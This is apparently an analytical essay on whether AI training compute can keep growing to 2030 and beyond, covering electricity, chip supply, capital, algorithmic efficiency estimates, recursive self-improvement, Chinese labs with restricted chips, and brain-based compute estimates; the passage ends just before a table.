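In 2023 Sarah Constantin concluded in the magazine Asterisk that buying far more GPUs could not make up for the end of transistor shrinking, which she expected around 2030 because of random heat fluctuations and the limits of lithography. In her view, memory was too slow. The best runs used about 60% of a GPU's peak speed, so a six-month run spent about two and a half months moving data. Memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. If developers accepted at most a doubling of the time spent moving data, training compute could grow no more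 than 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which Constantin described as "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

Each GPU comes with its own memory instead of sharing one channel with the whole cluster, so a company that buys ten times as many GPUs also gets ten times the total memory bandwidth. Links between chips become a limit only at a scale far larger than that of 2023 models.

Grok 4 soon exceeded the estimate, using about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Utilisation did not collapse, and Epoch AI found weak evidence, from 22 models, that it had risen by about 10% a year. Memory bandwidth on Nvidia's accelerators grew at least ninefold between 2020 and 2026, while the old trend implied less than a threefold gain.

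Constantin's essay allowed that training compute could grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030 if better software loosened the memory limit. The essay was right that continuing the trend at the time would take many more chips and far more money. That trend implied a 631-fold increase in training compute by 2030, or about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if GPT-4 is the starting point. Colossus 2 could now perform that much computation in about 250 days.

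### Electricity

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power that the chips and servers use, so the nine-month run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need 11 to 14 gigawatts in all. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing when it is complete in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so a developer would need four sites of that size.

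A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and SpaceXAI saved time at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, according to the summary *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. Quartz (2026) is less confident about wires and transformers. It also reports that Virginia now makes large new customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, which discourages speculative requests but raises the cost of a project that falls behind schedule.

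Better chips help most directly by reducing the power needed for a given amount of computing. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, using about 1.6 gigawatts. That is nearly twice the computing per gigawatt of Colossus 2, so Meta is presumably counting on newer chips. Blackwell chips would need about 3.1 gigawatts to provide the same capacity. However, H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, and Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is smaller at 16 bits.

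### Wafers, packaging and memory

The world probably makes enough chips for these runs, but one developer probably couldn't get that many. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. Sales would reach about 33 million in 2026 if they grew 2.5-fold, the annual rate Epoch AI reports. The 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 11 million of these, or a third, to finish in nine months, and 29 million, or almost all of them, to finish in 100 days.

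Producing enough silicon wafers is not the hardest part of building the cluster. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size. If two-thirds of them work, and each accelerator uses two, a wafer yields 20 accelerators, so 11.6 million accelerators take 580,000 wafers. A factory that produces 50,000 wafers a month could make them in a year. Bajarin put the cost of such a factory at $16 billion for a 5nm process, which is less than 2% of the $930 billion for the whole cluster. But a new factory takes years to build, and existing factories have other customers.

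Memory and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory stacks into one accelerator, are in shorter supply. Buying older chips makes both shortages worse. At 16-bit precision, matching one Rubin's peak speed takes 1.6 GB300s, so a buyer needs 60% more packages and 54% more memory. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports the investment bank Jefferies' view that the three remaining suppliers of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, have unprecedented power to set prices. Patel also expects memory to run short before power does.

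Neither shortage has stopped growth so far. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Each of those chips needs HBM and advanced packaging. Some of that supply may have come at the expense of other buyers, so total HBM and packaging capacity may not have grown as fast.

### Capital

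Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the combined capital spending of hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The richest companies could therefore afford a $93 billion cluster, but a $930 billion one would cost more than all the hyperscalers' capital spending in either year.

The hyperscalers are also running out of their own cash. Their capital spending is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis that The Next Web (2026) reported in July. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*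 reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, had raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold bonds. The Information concluded that capital was becoming the main bottleneck, ahead of chips.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, based on how Anthropic paid for its expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since provided nearly that much. Of the $34.5 billion lent for TPUs, Broadcom guarantees $30 billion against default. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% charged on most of the guaranteed debt.

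This is good evidence that lenders will finance clusters costing tens of billions of dollars, but weaker evidence that they will finance clusters costing hundreds of billions, because the guarantees rely on suppliers whose own business depends on AI. If demand fell, Broadcom would lose sales just when it had to cover Anthropic's payments.

### The forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would be as large an increase in compute over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. Whether anyone would attempt such a run depended on whether developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. The hyperscalers are already spending more than that in 2026 alone.

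The largest known training run, Grok 4's, is still 400 times smaller than the required 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Companies now disclose so little about their runs that the size of their data centres is a better guide. Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require 40-fold growth in four years, or 2.5-fold a year. Global sales of AI computing have grown at that rate since 2024.

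The forecast is therefore on track, but part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from better chips. With Blackwell chips alone, a nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 8.6 million accelerators, 18 gigawatts and almost $700 billion. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth has slowed further, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the Rubin chips.

### When spending stops growing

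Spending cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4-fold a year, partly because the company took a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power kept growing 4-fold a year while the world total grew 3-fold, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as total production.

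Total production of computing could not grow 4-fold a year for long, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers $1 trillion a plausible level of AI capital spending in 2027, which is almost 1% of world output. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending has to grow 2.7-fold a year to buy 4 times as much computing each year. It would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. If hardware did not improve, spending would have to reach $64 trillion, more than half of today's world output. Better chips would postpone the end of such growth by less than a year.

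Growth in research staff faces a similar limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, and there are not that many experienced AI researchers to hire. AI systems that do research themselves could remove this limit, but they also need computing power.

Chip progress matters much more once spending levels off. Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard. If spending stayed constant and chips didn't improve, hyperscalers would buy the same amount of computing every year. If computing per dollar instead improved by 35–49% a year, the same money would buy 1.7 to 2 times as much in total over four years, and 5 to 11 times as much over ten. Chip progress would then supply nearly all the growth in yearly purchases,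 up from about a quarter.

There is reason to expect the present expansion to last longer than this suggests, because AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to support much larger budgets. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and the company's spending on computing was still growing 4-fold a year in the third quarter. The analysts' forecasts may also be too low again. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast of AI capital spending for the year from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

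The other reason is that chips stay useful for longer than many investors assumed. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic took over Colossus 1, which dates from 2024. If owners buy chips at a constant rate and keep them for eight years instead of five, they eventually have 60% more computing power. If new chips were no better than old ones, companies would have little reason to scrap those that still worked. But the total number of chips would stop growing once the oldest wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

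## Better algorithms on unchanged hardware

Once the world's computing power stops growing, effective compute can rise only through better software. Researchers measure software progress by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less training compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. Despite its name, this measure also includes gains from better training data.

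### How fast software improves

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared how well 230 models predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. This was the standard figure for some time.

Newer studies use tests of ability instead, but models soon score near 100% on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one common scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

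C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta's models in the same Llama family share a training recipe, so comparing them gives an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much, so efficiency grew about 6-fold a year.

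The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4-fold progress, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. If the central figures are right, leading models would have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year with training compute frozen. They actually gained 0.55, so software would account for slightly more than half of recent progress. But Ho and colleagues had to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

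Other recent estimates vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers capability levels that earlier models had already reached. It tracks the model that reached each level with the least training compute, and finds a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted mean of 60-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed this work and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, including the later stages of training. It also collected the intervals in the table.

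The last column shows how long software improvements at each rate would take to match the gain from a new chip generation with 2.5 times the peak speed of the old one.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Time to replace a 2.5-fold faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | × 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | × 6 | 1–50 (across model families) | 6 months |
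| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | × 3.5 | 2–40 (95%) | 9 months |
| MIRI, overall judgement | × 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | × 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 5 months |

Nvidia has released a full generation of chips about every two years. At 3-fold a year, software improves 9-fold in that time, which equals the gain from 2.4 chip generations. Even at 2-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, software gains would make up for a missed generation in 16 months for a developer using old chips.

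The higher figures are doubtful. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough for that. Some of the apparent gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 implies slower progress, of 2- to 5-fold a year, because the two took about the same compute to train and gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge.

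The cost of running models has fallen too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study of open models, which found an efficiency gain of around 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012–2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

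The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened in larger models. At a stricter accuracy target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of 77. By contrast, a transformer without the main improvements since 2017 trailed the modern one by about the same factor at every size tested.

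A second important change was in how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. An OpenAI study in 2020 had favoured very large models with relatively little text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

For a typical notable model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

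| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | × 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | × 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else measured | × 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and both save more compute as models grow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total to the transformer.

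These figures rely on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend more than 100,000-fold. The total also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data may account for some of it, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data.

A later experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Progress from both together was 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, two years of software progress is equivalent to a 2.5-fold faster chip, which Nvidia also takes about two years to release.

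That rate is probably too low for the largest models, because the experiment was too small to capture gains that appear only at scale. However, the advantage of better data may shrink with scale. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can absorb so little, while a very large model may do better with more text, even if its quality is lower.

### Why scale limits software's contribution

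If an improvement saves more compute in larger models, part of what looks like steady software progress comes from applying an old invention at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimated this effect using an earlier version of the Gundlach study, which had higher totals. By its estimate, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, so software would take 17 months to match the gain from a chip 2.5 times as fast.

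Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, which developers can adopt only once. Gundlach and colleagues find that, as budgets rise, the efficiency of current mixture-of-experts models appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A developer who already uses transformers therefore can't count on the 63% rate continuing if the budget stops growing.

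The twofold figure may be too low. Forethought cites two studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold savings from mixture-of-experts designs. In both, the savings grew with scale. Savings that grow with scale would benefit the largest developers but make progress even more dependent on compute.

Researchers also need large experiments to recognise good ideas. An algorithm that saves 20% in a small model and 90% in a large one looks unremarkable until someone tests it in the large one. The opposite is also common. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

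All this weakens the claim that software can replace computing power more than the claim that it can replace new chips, because developers with fixed hardware could still buy more of the old chips. A bigger cluster of Blackwells gives the same savings as a smaller cluster of newer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has an economic model that allows a rough estimate of how much fixed hardware would slow progress. In that model, the growth rate of the task length AI can complete is proportional to the growth rate of compute, because research itself uses compute. If fixed hardware slowed compute growth from 5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, a task length that had doubled every 5 months would double every 6.4 months.

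Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely explanation. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, also improved results on some tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But they use much more computation for each answer, which increases the need for fast memory and links.

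### Can AI researchers speed up software by themselves?

So far human researchers have produced most of these improvements. If AI systems could do all of that work, better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, which could then improve the software further. Forethought, a research organisation, has argued that this loop could cause very fast progress with no new chips, a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion.

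Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling needs more work. Together these make each doubling take

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long and progress fades.

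Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI notes that some of these estimates are based on software progress of only 3-fold a year, and that a rate of 10-fold would raise them several times over. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a leading proponent of the argument, at one point put the median at about 3, then lowered it again because the hardware would be fixed. He reasoned that researchers may have made the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware in the past, and that no new scale would arrive in this scenario.

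The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Economists often describe such a case with the formula

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, both equal 1 today, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour cannot raise output above (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's pace, in line with the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. With ρ at −1, it is only twice today's pace. A bottleneck can therefore be real and still leave room for an enormous acceleration, since ten years of progress at 30 times the pace take four months.

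Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, wages rose, compute became cheaper, and the companies used more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how strongly compute per employee responded to the change in relative prices. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, compute limits progress however much labour is available.

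They got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour can replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour cannot replace compute |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The estimates differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of a single operation fell, so the cost of an experiment at close to full size rose faster than wages.

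Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole period, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

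The disagreement is about whether researchers have to test ideas at the full size of the newest training runs. Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that ability, each doubling of efficiency allows twice as many experiments as well as twice as many automated researchers. If they have to test at full size, better software doesn't allow any more experiments. The evidence that important gains appear only at scale suggests that changes in model design need full-size tests. It is less relevant to data, where many improvements come from trying different filters and mixtures, which automated researchers could do on their own.

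Work from 2026 identifies more possible bottlenecks but does not measure the central one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, training compute, compute for AI researchers and data as separate limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and calls this an important restriction. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

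There is also some direct evidence that AI already helps. By Epoch AI's count, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged code that represented very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that people can write much more code with AI's help, but it does not show that they need fewer or smaller experiments to improve a model.

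In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho expects automation to speed up progress but probably not to cause an explosion. He gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. Automated research would probably keep fixed hardware useful for longer, but nobody has shown that the research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of compute.

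### Laboratories with restricted chips

Chinese developers offer a partial test of what software can do with limited hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese companies have since had fewer and often worse chips than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

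DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on the H800, and Moonshot's technical report lists the same chip for its 2025 model, Kimi K2. Apart from its slower links, the H800 was a good chip of the 2022 generation. Neither disclosure shows which chips Moonshot used to train its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the calculation by Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer. For each model with downloadable weights, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on a fixed index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, that closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had been available for 64 days. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 because no open model had scored higher since.

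The delay is somewhat longer by other measures. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

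If the leaders' training compute grows 5-fold a year and their software improves 3-fold, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A rival with equally good software but a tenth of the compute would then be roughly 10 months behind. If software improves 10-fold a year, the delay is roughly 7 months, which is also the Chinese average since 2023. A rival three months behind would have only 2 to 2.7 times less compute than the leaders. So if Moonshot really had a tenth of their compute, it must have made up a factor of four or five in some other way.

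Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, could supply a factor of that size. Epoch AI judges, on patchy evidence, that it probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up similar accusations against Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. To the extent that the accusations are true, the Chinese models depended indirectly on the American chips used to train the models they copied.

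Chinese companies can also get around a shortage by renting chips through foreign cloud services or buying smuggled ones, so their real supply may be larger than the export rules would lead one to expect. They can also reuse methods that others have paid to discover. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with much less training compute. But American companies read Chinese research too, and Epoch AI doubts that copied methods favour the smaller developers enough to offset a tenfold shortage.

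The test scores may also overstate how close the followers are to the leaders. @IT reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on the best-known index but ranked only tenth on Vals Index v2, a set of more practical tasks for agents. Access to chips does not explain every delay. By Raschka's method, Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, although Amazon designs its own accelerators and faces no export controls.

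Chinese developers have not avoided the need for scale either. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Its 4-bit weights take up about 1.56 TB, and running it takes at least eight GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the leader, a gap of more than four months.

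The Chinese results are therefore good evidence that developers with limited hardware can reach a level of ability within months of the leaders reaching it, but weaker evidence that software could take the leaders further on the same hardware. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and the developer of the first human-level system would have no stronger model to learn from.

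## Estimates of the computing that human-level AI requires

A developer with no stronger model to copy must supply all the computing for human-level AI. Running the system requires a certain speed, measured in FLOP/s, and training it requires a total number of operations, measured in FLOP. Most published estimates of both start from the human brain because it is the only system that counts as human-level under every definition.

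### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's cells and their signals. The functional method takes the computing needed to roughly imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use. The communication method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information moves around the brain.

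He relied most on the mechanistic method. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the brain 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. The estimate is then

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

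One FLOP is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and the factor of 100 allows for complications. Carlsmith expects that learning also fits within this range. Brains have other ways of signalling, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so he doubts that they add much to the computing required.

The functional method gives a much wider range of answers:

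| Part of the brain | FLOP/s to imitate the part | Scaled to the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10⁹ | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, as modelled by recent neural networks | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, if it only classifies ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹–10¹² |

The estimates in the first and third rows are too low, because the retina and the visual cortex do much more than these tasks. The estimate in the second row may be too high, since nobody has shown that the retina's work needs such large networks.

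The limit method uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. A brain that runs on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature, which caps its FLOP/s at the same number if every operation erases at least one bit. The real figure is probably far lower, because neurons spend much of their energy moving signals.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warned that the science is far from settled and that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample. The figures also estimate how much computing would suffice, and a better design than the brain's might need much less.

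In 2020 Carlsmith compared these numbers with Nvidia's V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A B200 peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so one running at 40% utilisation matches his central estimate. The top of the mechanistic range would take 100 B200s, about one and a half racks. Only the unlikely figure of 10²¹ is more than one system can supply. It would take a million B200s, more than the whole Colossus 2 site.

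Present language models do less arithmetic per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. One that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of that estimate, to write five tokens a second, roughly a person's reading speed. Either such models lack abilities that need far more arithmetic, or human-level AI needs less arithmetic than the brain does.

### One gaming GPU

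In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimated a 75% probability that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people have had about three years to make such an AI efficient after learning how to build it.

Byrnes started with Carlsmith's mechanistic method but used lower values. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate of about 0.1 per second and one FLOP per spike, which put the brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He expected to save perhaps another factor of 100 by programming the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating neurons, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative ceiling for human-level AI, which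 is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 performs.

His argument about memory is weaker. He guessed that language models already store most of the kinds of knowledge that about a tenth of the cortex holds, and that the amount of this knowledge one person has would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 GB, which the RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second.

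In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew that figure after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He raised his ceiling to 100 GB but kept the 75%, partly because he thinks a brain uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment. The higher ceiling weakens the claim about gaming PCs more than he allowed, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory. Even if the card could hold 100 GB, reading it all once at full memory speed would take a tenth of a second. The claim about data-centre accelerators is unaffected, because a GB200 has 186 GB of memory and could read 100 GB 80 times a second.

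Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, objected to Byrnes's count in a comment on the essay, arguing that an efficient circuit takes up far more space than the information it stores because compressing the circuit makes it slower to use. A machine would then have to store all 10¹⁴ synapses and read about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes replied that the language model GPT-3 seems to do more thinking per FLOP than the brain's language areas, despite being far more compact.

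New accelerators have reduced this problem but not removed it. Five or six Rubins supply 10¹⁴ bytes a second of memory bandwidth, but storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 TB, or about five full Rubin racks. Hundreds of copies of the AI could share those racks, as users share one language model now, so the cost per copy could still be low. The copies could not fully share the racks if each learned from experience by changing its own parameters, which Byrnes considers essential for real AGI. Each copy would then need extra memory for the parameters it changed, and possibly its own five racks. Links matter too, because such a model would be spread over several racks, and communication is slower between racks than within one.

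Other estimates vary more widely. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one was built. That is about 300 B200s at 40% utilisation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were ultimately enough, but Byrnes could find no written argument for this.

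### From one lifetime to biological anchors

Byrnes estimates that raising a child to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, those 20 years come to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that training takes several hundred million times as much computing as a year of use. Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference, so anyone estimating training compute has to assume how efficiently a machine will learn.

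In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used six biological quantities, or anchors, to make alternative estimates of the computing that training would require with 2020 methods.

Three of the anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. The blogger Scott Alexander traces the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. At 10 FLOP per parameter, such a network would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and by the scaling trends of the time its training would take

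H × 10³⁰ FLOP

where H is the effective horizon in seconds. This is roughly how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. The feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but it could take years when it runs a company. H therefore ranges from one second to a billion, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

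The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of her report. The last two columns are a rough update to 2026, which assumes that software has cut the requirement 3-fold or 10-fold a year since 2020.

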